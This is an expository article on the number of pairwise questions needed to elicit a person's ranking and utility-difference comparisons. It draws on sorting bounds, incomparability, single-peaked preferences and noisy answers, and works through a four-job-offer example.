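# How many questions it takes to elicit ordinal and cardinal preferences in full

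## What is being elicited, and what counts as a question

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking. Decision analysts do it before advising on a choice, economists and psychologists do it to study how people value things, and streaming platforms do it to decide what to recommend. The result is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

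Such numbers can carry two kinds of information. The ordinal part of a person's preferences is their ranking of outcomes. The cardinal part is the relative size of improvements, such as whether moving from a bad job to a tolerable one is a bigger gain than moving from the tolerable job to a good one. Economists have long been warier of the cardinal part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure it accurately, so social scientists should keep to rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought it back by deriving it from preferences among gambles. Whether people can reliably compare improvements directly is still disputed.

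### Four job offers

Suppose a person has four job offers, A, B, C and D, whose utilities are 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The gaps between successive offers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The questioner cannot see these numbers, and the person may be unable to state them, but the reader can use them to check every answer.

An ordinal question about the offers is "Would you rather have B or C?" The person answers B, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. A question that compares differences is "Which is the bigger improvement, having A instead of B, or having B instead of D?" The person picks A instead of B, because that gains 0.6 and the other gains 0.4. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, phrase such a question as a swap. The person imagines holding two objects and picks the trade he or she would rather accept. Someone holding B and D, for instance,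 might choose between trading B for A and trading D for C.

The harder type of question earns its place once chance comes in. Suppose the person can keep B for certain, or give it up for a gamble that ends in A or D with equal probability. The ranking is compatible with either choice. In expected utility the gamble is worth 0.5 and B only 0.4, so someone who maximises expected utility should gamble. The single comparison above is enough to show this, without any numbers: if going from B to A is a bigger gain than going from D to B, then B lies below the halfway point between D and A. (The argument takes for granted that one and the same utility function governs judgements of improvement and choices among gambles.)

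### Preference systems and consistency

Jansen and his co-authors built a formal framework for people whose ordinal and cardinal preferences may be incomplete. It starts with a set of n consequences, the possible outcomes that the preferences concern. In the example, n is 4.

The ordinal part is a relation R1, a set of ordered pairs. If (a, b) is in R1, the person finds a at least as desirable as b. Each pair also represents an exchange of b for a. The cardinal part is a relation R2 between exchanges. If R2 holds between (a, b) and (c, d), replacing b by a is at least as desirable as replacing d by c. Since R2 relates only pairs in R1, it never concerns changes for the worse. The set of consequences together with R1 and R2 is a preference system, and either relation may be incomplete.

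For the four offers, leaving aside the empty exchange of an offer for itself, there are six exchanges:

| Exchange | Gain in utility |
|---|---|
| A in place of D | 1.0 |
| A in place of C | 0.9 |
| A in place of B | 0.6 |
| B in place of D | 0.4 |
| B in place of C | 0.3 |
| C in place of D | 0.1 |

R2 contains the order of the rows. It does not contain the right-hand column.

The definitions so far allow the two relations to contradict each other. A preference system is consistent if some utility function u, with values between 0 and 1, represents it, which means that u meets two conditions. Whenever (a, b) is in R1, u(a) must be at least u(b), with equality exactly when the person is indifferent between a and b. Whenever R2 ranks the exchange (a, b) at least as high as (c, d), u(a) − u(b) must be at least u(c) − u(d), with equality exactly when the person is indifferent between the two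 exchanges.

Jansen and colleagues test whether answers are consistent by treating the n utilities as unknowns and adding one more, a margin ε. Every strict answer must hold by at least ε, and every indifference must hold exactly. A linear program (a routine for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the largest possible ε, and the answers are consistent if it is above zero. With all comparisons of the four offers known, the step in utility from D to C must be at least ε. The step from C to B must exceed that by at least ε, so it is at least 2ε, and the step from B to A must exceed the other two combined by at least ε, so it is at least 4ε. The three steps total at least 7ε and must fit between 0 and 1, so the largest margin is 1/7. If the person had also said that B in place of C was a bigger gain than A in place of C, no positive margin would exist, because that answer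 puts B above A.

The number of questions needed depends partly on whether preferences are assumed to be transitive. The 2018 paper requires both R1 and R2 to be transitive: if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) restates the framework without that requirement. Consistency alone does not imply transitivity, because a representing utility function must agree with the person's rankings but may also order pairs the person cannot compare. A person could rank A over B and B over C, find A and C impossible to compare, and still have a representing utility function. A questioner who filled in the missing pair by transitivity would be wrong about that person, so skipping such questions requires transitivity as a separate assumption.

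### Two ways of having no favourite

Someone who declines to pick between B and C may be indifferent, judging them equally good, or may find them incomparable, unable to rank them at all. Indifference puts both (B, C) and (C, B) into R1, while incomparability puts in neither.

The standard way to tell the two apart is the small-improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies to a choice between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. In the job case, the questioner raises C's salary slightly. If B and C were equal before the raise, the person must now prefer C, so if they still cannot choose, the offers were not equal. The test requires an extra question and a consequence that was not on the original list.

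*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) describes the contrast as one between information and lack of information. This is right for a pair nobody has asked about, but too simple for a person who has thought hard and reports that the options do not compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps that further reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close. Its example is a person who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. A gap that nothing will close is itself information about the person's preferences. Because incomparable pairs and unasked pairs are both absent from R1, the elicitation procedure of Jansen and colleagues keeps a separate list of the pairs that the person has declared incomparable.

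An ordinal question therefore has four possible answers: the first offer is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the respondent cannot say. Many surveys allow only the first two. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on interviews in which participants had to decide, for example, whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live ten more years and has one dependent or to a patient who would live twenty more years and has none. Together with earlier studies, the interviews support the view that people experience indecision over such pairs and can report it. A forced choice hides this indecision because it records an arbitrary pick in the same way as a firm preference.

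### What complete answers leave open

Suppose the person has answered every question, so the questioner knows R1 and R2 completely. How much of the utility function does the questioner then know?

Comparisons of differences cannot determine where the utility scale starts or how long it is, because adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no answer. The usual convention, used for instance in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022), is to give the best consequence a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Setting A to 1 and D to 0 leaves only the utility b of offer B and the utility c of offer C unknown.

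The ranking alone requires 0 < c < b < 1. On a sheet of graph paper with b on one axis and c on the other, that is a triangle with area 1/2. Each comparison of differences then adds a straight cut:

- A over B is a bigger gain than B over D, so 1 − b > b, and b is below 1/2.
- B over C is a bigger gain than C over D, so b − c > c, and c is below b/2.

The remaining region is a smaller triangle with area 1/16, one eighth of the area the ranking left. The other comparisons in the table don't shrink it further. The triangle contains the true point (b = 0.4, c = 0.1), the pair from the consistency test (b = 3/7, c = 1/7), and the pair b = 0.05, c = 0.01, which describes somebody for whom every offer except A is nearly worthless. People with these three pairs of values give identical answers to every question about the four offers.

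Exact ties are the exception, because an indifference gives an equation rather than an inequality, and enough equations can determine the numbers. If the person judged all three steps equal, b would have to be 2/3 and c would have to be 1/3. Such ties can't be relied on with a handful of real job offers.

The difficulty disappears when the set of consequences is rich enough. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) proves that, on a set without gaps, comparisons of differences determine everything about the utility function except its zero point and unit. A proof in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows how this works by finding a consequence exactly halfway between a better and a worse one, then the halfway points within each half, and so on. The job seeker has no offer worth 0.5, so the procedure fails at its first step.

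A questioner who may invent new options can keep shrinking the region by asking more questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) studies people whose utility is a weighted sum of d attributes. Getting within an error of ε takes at least some constant times d · log(1/ε) pairwise questions. This number grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no finite number of questions brings the error to zero.

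For these reasons, Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, describes elicitation as narrowing the set of possible utility functions step by step, without asking about utility directly. Eliciting preferences in full on a finite list therefore means learning all of R1 and R2, not the numbers 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

### Three senses of "how many questions"

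The simplest count includes every possible question. Four offers form six pairs, and n consequences form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For ten consequences, Jansen and colleagues count 45 ordinal questions and 4,950 comparisons of differences.

Computer scientists describe how fast such counts rise by their order of growth, which ignores constant factors and terms that become negligible for large n. *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta* (Knuth, 1976) sets out the notation. A quantity is O(f(n)) if it stays below some constant times f(n) once n is large, Ω(f(n)) if it stays above some positive constant times f(n), and Θ(f(n)) if it does both. The number of pairs is of order n², so doubling the number of consequences roughly quadruples it. The full list of comparisons of differences is of order n⁴, so doubling n multiplies its length by about sixteen. For small n, the constants can matter more than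 the order of growth.

A different count includes only the questions whose answers the questioner can't infer from earlier ones. It depends on the order of the questions as well as on n. For a person who ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst, asking about A and B, then B and C, then C and D settles the ranking in three answers, because transitivity supplies the other three pairs. If the questioner starts with A and D, then A and C, then B and D, those answers don't imply the order of any neighbouring pair, so all six questions are needed.

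The information bound is a lower limit on the number of questions any method needs in the worst case. Four offers have 24 possible strict rankings (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A yes/no answer divides them into those that fit "yes" and those that fit "no", and the larger group contains at least half. In the worst case, each answer leaves the larger group. At least 12 rankings then remain after one question, followed by 6, 3, 2 and 1, so identifying the ranking takes at least five questions. In general, k yes/no questions can separate at most 2 to the power k possibilities, so telling N possibilities apart takes at least log2 N questions, rounded up. UAF's *Outline for November 19, 2025* (2025), a set of computer science course notes, derives this bound from a tree of questions with one possibility at the end of each branch.

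The lower bound of five questions applies to the worst case, so it is consistent with the earlier example, where three sufficed. A method that finishes in three questions for one ranking must need at least five for some other ranking. If some rankings are more likely than others, the average can also fall below the bound.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that five questions of the permitted type are enough. It would hold even if the questioner could ask about any group of rankings ("Is it one of these twelve?"), but in practice the questions compare two offers or two exchanges. In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) studied how far one can restrict the permitted questions without losing performance. They found that a questioner needs a repertoire of roughly 1.25 to the power n different questions to match the best unrestricted strategy on average, whatever the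 probabilities of the n possible objects. That is far fewer than the 2 to the power n groups one could ask about, but still exponential in n.

All three counts assume that the person answers without error, and they depend on how much one answer can convey. A question with four possible answers gives the same information as two yes/no questions ("Is B at least as good as C?" and "Is C at least as good as B?"), so it can at best cut the possibilities to a quarter. If the person's preferences need not be transitive, each of the six pairs of offers can receive any of the four answers, independently of the rest. R1 then has 4 to the power 6, or 4,096, possible versions, and quartering 4,096 down to one takes six questions. The information bound therefore equals the number of pairs, and the questioner has to ask about every pair.

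## Ranking the consequences: how many pairwise questions are needed

Asking about every pair of n consequences takes n(n − 1)/2 questions. Each consequence forms a pair with n − 1 others, so the product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. That makes 6 questions for four job offers, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. At ten seconds an answer, ten offers take under eight minutes and a hundred take almost fourteen hours.

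Most of these questions are unnecessary if the person can rank every pair and has transitive preferences. The ordinal part R1 is then a single ranking from best to worst. Finding it means putting n items in order by comparing two at a time, which computer scientists call sorting.

### Sorting the offers

There are n! possible rankings of n consequences (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), so the information bound for sorting is log2(n!), rounded up. Ten consequences have 3,628,800 rankings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 21.8, so no method can guarantee the full ranking in fewer than 22 questions. That is roughly half the number of pairs, which is 45. The gap widens as n grows, because log2(n!) grows roughly as n log2 n while the number of pairs grows as n squared. For a hundred consequences, the bound is 525 questions and there are 4,950 pairs.

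Binary insertion is a simple method that comes close to the bound. The questioner keeps a ranked list and adds one consequence at a time, comparing each new consequence with the middle item in the part of the list where it could still belong. Suppose the four job offers are added in the order B, D, C, A.

1. B or D? The person picks B, so the list is B, D.
2. C could go in three places. C or B? The person picks B, so C goes somewhere below B.
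3. C or D? The person picks C, so the list is B, C, D.
4. A could go in four places. A or C? The person picks A, which rules out the two lowest places.
5. A or B? The person picks A, and the ranking is A, B, C, D.

The questioner never has to ask about A and D, because A beats C and C beats D. No order of arrival needs more than five questions, and a third of the orders need only four, because one question is sometimes enough to place the third offer. If the person judges a new offer equal to one on the list, it takes the same place and the insertion ends early.

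The k-th consequence added to the ranking has k possible places, and finding the right one takes at most log2 k questions, rounded up. For ten consequences, the maximum total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 25 questions.

The saving depends on adaptive questioning, which means choosing each question based on the answers so far. A questionnaire fixed in advance must contain all 45 pairs, because any two consequences might turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, and only a direct comparison can show which neighbour ranks higher.

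### The exact minimum for short lists

In 1950 the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus conjectured that no sorting method beats binary insertion. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson disproved this in 1959. Binary insertion wastes questions whenever the number of possible places for a new item is not a power of two. For example, an item with three possible places may need two questions, which are enough to distinguish four places.

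Ford and Johnson chose the order of insertion to avoid much of this waste. With five items, their method first compares A with B and C with D, then compares the two winners. Suppose A beats B, C beats D and A beats C. These three questions rank A above C and C above D. The fifth item, E, has four possible places in this ranking, so inserting it takes two questions. B is already known to rank below A, so at most four places remain for it, and inserting it also takes two questions. The total is seven, against eight for binary insertion.

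Stober and Weiß (2022) report in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that the Ford–Johnson method meets the information bound for every list of up to 11 items. The exact minimum for ten consequences is therefore 22. At 12 items the bound is 29, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that 29 questions are not enough. Stober and Weiß ran a similar search for 16, 17 and 18 items and found minimums of 46, 50 and 54. Their result for 16 disproved Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough.

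| Consequences | Pairs | Binary insertion (worst case) | Information bound | Exact minimum (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| 12 | 66 | 33 | 29 | 30 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| 18 | 153 | 59 | 53 | 54 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 525 | unknown |

Mathematicians now know the exact minimum number of questions for every n up to 22, and it exceeds the information bound by at most one. A better sorting method would therefore barely reduce the number of questions for lists that a person could plausibly work through. Reducing it further requires asking for less than the full ranking or knowing something about the person beforehand.

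Finding only the best of n items takes n − 1 comparisons, or 9 for ten offers. Even finding the item at a position near the middle takes many fewer comparisons than ranking every item. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (Cremer, 2026) gives a method that finds the seventh of 16 items in 28 comparisons, whereas sorting all 16 takes 46. An earlier computer search had ruled out anything lower than 28.

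### When the person cannot rank some pairs

Sorting can take many more questions when "I can't say" is a possible answer. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) covers partially ordered sets, or posets, in which the ranking is transitive but some pairs may be incomparable. If there is no limit on the number of incomparable pairs, the worst case is exactly n(n − 1)/2 questions, one for each pair.

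The worst case is a person who can't rank any of the consequences. Suppose this person has answered "I can't say" to 44 of the 45 questions about ten consequences. We still can't infer the last answer, because someone who ranks only that pair has transitive preferences. Transitivity implies a new ranking only from two existing ones, and this person has given none.

Incomparability is not transitive either. Someone may be unable to rank offer C against offer B, or against B with a slightly higher salary, and still prefer the higher-paid version of B to the original. So if two offers are each incomparable with C, we cannot infer from this how they compare with each other.

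Some answers can still be inferred. If a person ranks A over B and B over C, and finds D incomparable with both A and C, then D must also be incomparable with B. If D were better than B, it would also be better than C, and if D were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Likewise, in any ranked chain, the items better than a new item are at the top, the items worse than it are at the bottom, and the items incomparable with it are in between, so two binary searches find the two boundaries.

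The number of questions then depends on the width w, the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable consequences. A poset of width w splits into w chains, so a questioner can insert each new consequence by searching every chain in turn. This takes on the order of w · n · log n questions. Daskalakis and colleagues reduced this to order n(w + log n) by weighting the searches, so that a search uses few questions when its result rules out few possibilities. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their results also cover preferences with ties and cases where the questioner does not know w beforehand.

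Daskalakis and colleagues prove that 2n log2 n + 8wn + 2w log2 w questions are enough for n consequences and a width of w. For 1,000 consequences and a width of 3, that is about 44,000 questions, compared with 499,500 pairs. For ten consequences, the constant factors push the bound above 45, the total number of pairs, whatever the width. The searches may still save questions for a particular person, but a questioner who allows for incomparability among ten offers may have to ask all 45.

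Finding only the consequences that are not worse than any other takes far fewer questions. Daskalakis and colleagues gave a randomised method that, for a long list of n consequences with fixed width w, finds them in about (w + 1)/2 · n questions on average, or about two questions per consequence when the width is 3. *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets* (2026) proves that the leading term cannot be improved.

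### What known structure saves

The figure of 22 for ten consequences assumes that all 3,628,800 rankings are possible, but often some can be ruled out in advance. If offer A is the same job as C with better pay, and B is the same job as D with better pay, the questioner can assume the answers for two of the six pairs. Only 6 of the 24 rankings of the four offers remain, and three questions are enough to merge the two chains, A over C and B over D, into one ranking.

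*Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024) describes the general rule. If e rankings are compatible with what the questioner already knows, finding the person's ranking takes at least log2 e questions in the worst case, and a constant multiple of log2 e is always enough. The upper bound relies on a 1984 result by Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks, who showed that while more than one ranking remains possible, there is always a pair whose comparison rules out at least a fixed fraction of the remaining rankings, whichever way the person answers.

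**Single-peaked preferences.** Suppose ten versions of a job differ only in weekly hours. A person with single-peaked preferences has a favourite and, on each side of it, prefers versions closer to it. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) gives a method for finding such a ranking in at most n − 2 + log2 n questions, with the logarithm rounded up. The questioner first finds the favourite by binary search, comparing neighbouring versions. If the person prefers 32 hours to 28, for example, the favourite is at 32 or above. This search takes at most four questions for ten versions. The second choice must be one of the favourite's two neighbours, and one question settles which. Each later question places one more version, and the last version needs no question. The total is at most 12 questions for ten versions and 105 for a hundred, compared with information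 bounds of 22 and 525 for unrestricted rankings.

The number of questions can't go much lower than that. The worst version must have either the fewest or the most hours, and once it is removed, the next worst must again have the fewest or the most hours of those left. Ten versions therefore have 2^9 single-peaked rankings, and distinguishing between these rankings takes at least nine questions.

Conitzer's method requires strict preferences and a known order along the line. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) reports that practitioners rarely know that order in advance. When the order is unknown, Conitzer's second method uses the complete ranking of one other person whose preferences are single-peaked along the same order. It takes at most 4n − 6 questions. For ten consequences, this maximum is 34, which is more than sorting from scratch requires. It falls below the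 information bound for unrestricted rankings only when there are about 36 or more consequences.

Even fewer questions are needed under the stronger assumption that the consequences have known numerical positions and the person ranks them purely by distance from an ideal point. A preference for 30 hours over 40 then shows that the ideal is below 35. Ten positions have at most 45 such midpoints, which divide the line into at most 46 intervals, each with one ranking. Six questions are enough to find the right interval. In general, Conitzer guarantees at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ questions for n consequences. But the assumption requires the person to mind five hours too many exactly as much as five hours too few. Conitzer's counterexample is a voter who wants a budget as large as possible up to 500 and strongly objects to anything above that. This voter's preferences are single-peaked, but no ideal point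 reproduces them.

The saving shrinks if the alternatives are arranged on a branching tree instead of a line. In *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, Dey and Misra (2016) required preferences to be single-peaked along every path through the tree. The number of questions per person is then of order n log ℓ, where ℓ is the number of end points of the tree. A line has two end points, which gives order n. In a star, where one central alternative connects to all the others, the centre must come first or second but the others can be in any order, so the number of questions goes back to order n log n.

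**Positions in several dimensions.** Job offers usually differ in several respects, such as pay, hours and distance from home. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, treat each item as a point in a space with d dimensions and assume that the person ranks items by their distance from an ideal point. They also assume that the questioner knows the items' positions and that the person answers consistently. In two dimensions, the questioner learns from each answer which side of a line the ideal point is on. The number of possible rankings of n items grows only as n to the power 2d. Their formula gives at most 916 rankings for ten items in two dimensions, so the information bound falls from 22 questions to 10. For a hundred items, it falls from 525 to 24.

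Their method takes the items in random order and goes through the pairs, asking about a pair only if the known positions and earlier answers don't already determine the answer. If all possible rankings are equally likely, it needs on the order of d log n questions on average. In simulations with a hundred random points and between 1 and 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the information bound. However, even in two dimensions, certain arrangements of the items can require n − 1 questions. A questioner who instead chooses pairs at random must ask about almost all of them.

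Jamieson and Nowak also tried an error-tolerant version on human judgements of how similar a hundred sounds were. It used 14.5 per cent of the pairs when the sounds were modelled in two dimensions and 18.5 per cent in three. The resulting rankings disagreed with the judgements on 31 and 29 per cent of pairs respectively. Most of that error came from the spatial assumption, since the fitted positions alone disagreed with 23 and 21 per cent of the judgements. More questions within the same model could have removed only the remaining eight percentage points.

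### Wrong answers

A wrong answer can do more damage in a sort than in a full questionnaire. Suppose that at step 4 of the binary insertion above, the person mistakenly picks C over A. The questioner then looks for A's place below C, asks about A and D, and ends with the ranking B, C, A, D. This ranking also puts B above A, which the person never said.

The questioner gets no warning either, because binary insertion asks only about pairs that the earlier answers leave open, so no answer can contradict them. If the questioner had asked about all six pairs, the extra answers would have exposed the same slip by producing a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The cycle shows that an answer is wrong, but not which one.

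Repeating a question helps if each answer's error is independent of the others. One method is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer, but for a reliable ranking the number of repetitions has to grow with log n. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the minimum number of questions needed for long lists. If one answer in ten is wrong, it is about 2.28 · n log2 n, compared with n log2 n without errors. Most of the increase arises because an answer with that error rate carries only about half a bit of information. The rest comes from the questions needed to confirm the order of each pair of neighbours in the final ranking.

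People may well repeat their mistakes, though, because they remember their earlier answers or misjudge an option for a lasting reason. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, studied errors that stay the same when a question is repeated. No method can then recover the exact ranking reliably. If fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, on the order of n log n comparisons are still enough to produce, with high probability, a ranking that places every item within order log n places of its true position. Jamieson and Nowak partly get around repeated errors by using third items. If k lies between i and j, the person's answers about i and k and about k and j are evidence about i and j. This works poorly for close neighbours, which have few or no items between them.

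Showing the person a complete ranking and asking for one correction at a time doesn't improve on the order of growth of ordinary sorting. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) proved that this method takes on the order of n log n rounds when every correction is right. Each false correction can add on the order of n rounds, because the questioner must always propose a ranking. If the proposals could instead be sets of pairwise guesses that contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a false correction would add only a constant number of rounds.

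## Counting every comparison of differences

An ordinal question concerns two consequences, while a comparison of differences concerns two exchanges, each involving two consequences. The number of exchanges among n consequences is of order n², so the cardinal list, which pairs these exchanges, is of order n⁴.

According to Jansen and colleagues, the full list has n²(n² − 1)/2 questions. The ordered pair (a, b) stands for having a instead of b. There are n choices for a and n for b, so there are n² ordered pairs. Each question compares two different ordered pairs. The first can be any of the n² and the second any of the other n² − 1, and halving the product corrects for counting every question twice. With ten consequences, there are 100 ordered pairs and 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 questions, compared with 45 for the ordinal part.

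### What the 4,950 questions include

Suppose the person ranks the ten consequences strictly from best to worst. Of the 100 ordered pairs, 45 are improvements, 45 are the same improvements in reverse, and 10 pair a consequence with itself. Many of the questions comparing two of these pairs sound absurd. For the four job offers, the full list has 120 questions, including "Which is the bigger improvement, having A instead of D, or having D instead of A?" and "Which is the bigger improvement, having B instead of B, or having C instead of C?"

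Since R2 never contains a change for the worse, the long list makes sense only if the questioner knows nothing about R1. The questioner then can't tell which ordered pairs are improvements, and if the person is indifferent among all ten consequences, R1 contains all 100 ordered pairs. Jansen and colleagues therefore present the formula as an upper limit that applies "without further refinements", and use it to motivate methods that avoid comparing differences directly. The smaller counts of 990, 540 and 330 are not in their paper but rest on the elementary proofs that follow.

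The proofs assume that the person's preferences are consistent, so that some utility function u represents them, and that the person can compare any two exchanges. If an inequality between utility differences holds for every u that fits the ranking, the person's answer must agree with it. Without the assumption that the person can compare any two exchanges, the questioner could work out which answer the person would give if they had one, but not whether they had one.

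### Keeping only the improvements

Once the questioner knows the strict ranking, the 4,950 questions fall into six kinds.

| Comparison | Questions for n = 10 | What the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement with improvement | 990 | Depends on the pair |
| Worsening with worsening | 990 | Same answer as the reversed question |
| Improvement with worsening | 2,025 | The improvement is better |
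| Improvement with no change | 450 | The improvement is better |
| No change with worsening | 450 | No change is better |
| No change with no change | 45 | Equal |

Four of the six rows follow from the signs of the differences alone. An improvement has a positive difference in utility, a worsening has a negative one, and keeping the same consequence has a difference of zero.

The 900 questions that involve exactly one "no change" are equivalent to ordinal questions. Asking whether having A instead of B is better than having B instead of B is the same as asking whether A is better than B. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* uses this equivalence to define when a ranking matches a set of comparisons of differences. In the full list for ten consequences, each of the 45 ordinal questions appears in this form 20 times, because either direction of the pair can be compared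 with any of the ten "no change" pairs.

Comparisons between two worsenings duplicate comparisons between two improvements. If u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d), then multiplying both sides by −1 gives u(b) − u(a) less than u(d) − u(c). So if moving from B to A is a bigger gain than moving from D to C, moving from A to B must be a bigger loss than moving from C to D. (This treats a loss as exactly the size of the gain that would undo it, as any single utility function must.)

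Only comparisons between two improvements are left. With n consequences, there are n(n − 1)/2 improvements, one for each pair. Ten consequences give 45 improvements and 45 × 44/2 = 990 comparisons. The four job offers give 6 improvements and 15 comparisons.

### Nested exchanges

The ranking also implies the answers to many of the 990 comparisons. When the consequences are listed from best to worst, each is separated from the next by a step in utility, which is positive because the ranking is strict. Every improvement covers one or more consecutive steps. With the four job offers, having A instead of D covers all three steps and having B instead of C covers only the middle one, so the first improvement must be larger.

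Two exchanges are nested if the run of steps for one contains the run for the other. The longer run is then always the bigger improvement. For the offers,

u(A) − u(D) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(D)],

and since the first and last brackets are positive, the total must exceed the middle bracket. The same argument works if the two exchanges share an end. Having A instead of C beats having A instead of B, because it covers the step from B to A and the step from C to B as well.

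The count of nested comparisons uses C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k consequences from n. Two different improvements involve three or four consequences in total.

Any three consequences, ranked A, B and C from best to worst, give three improvements and so three comparisons between improvements. Two of these comparisons are nested, because having A instead of C contains each of the other two improvements. The ranking does not settle the third, which compares having A instead of B with having B instead of C.

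Any four consequences can form two pairs in three ways, so they also give three comparisons that involve all four. For the job offers, these are:

- A instead of D, compared with B instead of C (nested)
- A instead of C, compared with B instead of D (overlapping)
- A instead of B, compared with C instead of D (disjoint)

The number of comparisons between improvements is therefore 3 × C(n, 3) + 3 × C(n, 4). For ten consequences this is 360 + 630 = 990, which agrees with the earlier count. The entry *Tritriangular numbers* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the same identity. Each set of three consequences gives two nested comparisons and each set of four gives one, so ten consequences give 240 + 210 = 450. Removing the nested comparisons leaves 540 questions for ten consequences and 6 for the four job offers.

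Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, argues that a mere ranking gives some information about utility differences, though economists often hold that it gives none. Comparisons between a gain and a loss, and between nested exchanges, come out the same for every utility function that fits the ranking. He also identifies what the ranking leaves open. In exactly a third of the 24 possible strict rankings of four consequences a, b, c and d, the order alone does not show which difference is greater, a over b or c over d.

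The job offers show how such a comparison can go either way. With utilities of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, having A instead of B gains 0.6 and having B instead of D gains 0.4. Taking the square root of every utility preserves the ranking but changes the first gain to about 0.37 and the second to about 0.63. The answers to the nested comparisons stay the same under this change and any other that preserves the ranking.

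Psychologists who study perception leave nested comparisons out of their experiments for a related reason. In difference scaling, an observer sees two pairs of stimuli and judges which pair differs more. In *MLDS*, Knoblauch and Maloney use the example of scatterplots with different degrees of correlation. An observer who could put the scatterplots in order but could not compare differences would still answer every nested question correctly. Including these questions could make it look as though the observer was judging differences when they were only using the order.

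However, a question with a predictable answer can still serve as a check. Knoblauch and Maloney describe a test that requires nested comparisons because it checks whether an observer judges an interval to be larger than any interval inside it. A decision analyst might also include a few nested comparisons to find out whether the person has understood the task. These comparisons are redundant only if the questioner already trusts the ranking and the person's consistency.

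### Overlapping exchanges

Two exchanges overlap if they share some steps but each also has steps of its own. Having A instead of C and having B instead of D overlap in the step from C to B. Removing the shared step from both sides does not change which side is bigger. In symbols, the inequality

u(A) − u(C) > u(B) − u(D)

becomes

u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D)

after u(B) moves to the left and u(C) to the right. The second inequality compares two disjoint exchanges, A instead of B and C instead of D. With the example utilities, the first comparison is 0.9 against 0.4 and the second is 0.6 against 0.1. Both differ by 0.5, since the shared step of 0.3 has dropped out of each side.

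*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* states this rule for ties as an axiom, called the crossover axiom: replacing y by x is exactly as big an improvement as replacing w by z if and only if replacing z by x is exactly as big an improvement as replacing w by y. On a finite list of consequences, the rule for strict answers follows from consistency, because it only rearranges an inequality between utilities.

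Each set of four consequences has one overlapping comparison and one disjoint comparison, and a single answer settles both. The questioner can drop another C(n, 4) questions, one for each set. For ten consequences this removes 210 questions and leaves 330, and for the four offers it removes 1 and leaves 5.

The same reduction appears in work on Golomb rulers, which are rulers on which no two distances between marks are equal. If each consequence is a mark placed at its utility, comparing two exchanges is like comparing two distances. Beck, Bogart and Pham (2011), in *Enumeration of Golomb Rulers and Acyclic Orientations of Mixed Graphs*, classify rulers by which distances are longer than which others. They, too, treat comparisons between nested distances as settled and cancel the shared part of overlapping ones, so only comparisons between separate runs of steps remain.

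### The five questions for four offers

For the job offers, these questions remain:

1. Is having A instead of B a bigger improvement than having B instead of C? (0.6 against 0.3)
2. Is having A instead of B a bigger improvement than having B instead of D? (0.6 against 0.4)
3. Is having A instead of C a bigger improvement than having C instead of D? (0.9 against 0.1)
4. Is having B instead of C a bigger improvement than having C instead of D? (0.3 against 0.1)
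5. Is having A instead of B a bigger improvement than having C instead of D? (0.6 against 0.1)

The first four questions each involve three offers, and there are C(4, 3) = 4 ways to choose three offers from four. The fifth involves all four offers. In general, each set of three consequences leaves one question, and so does each set of four, so the total is C(n, 3) + C(n, 4).

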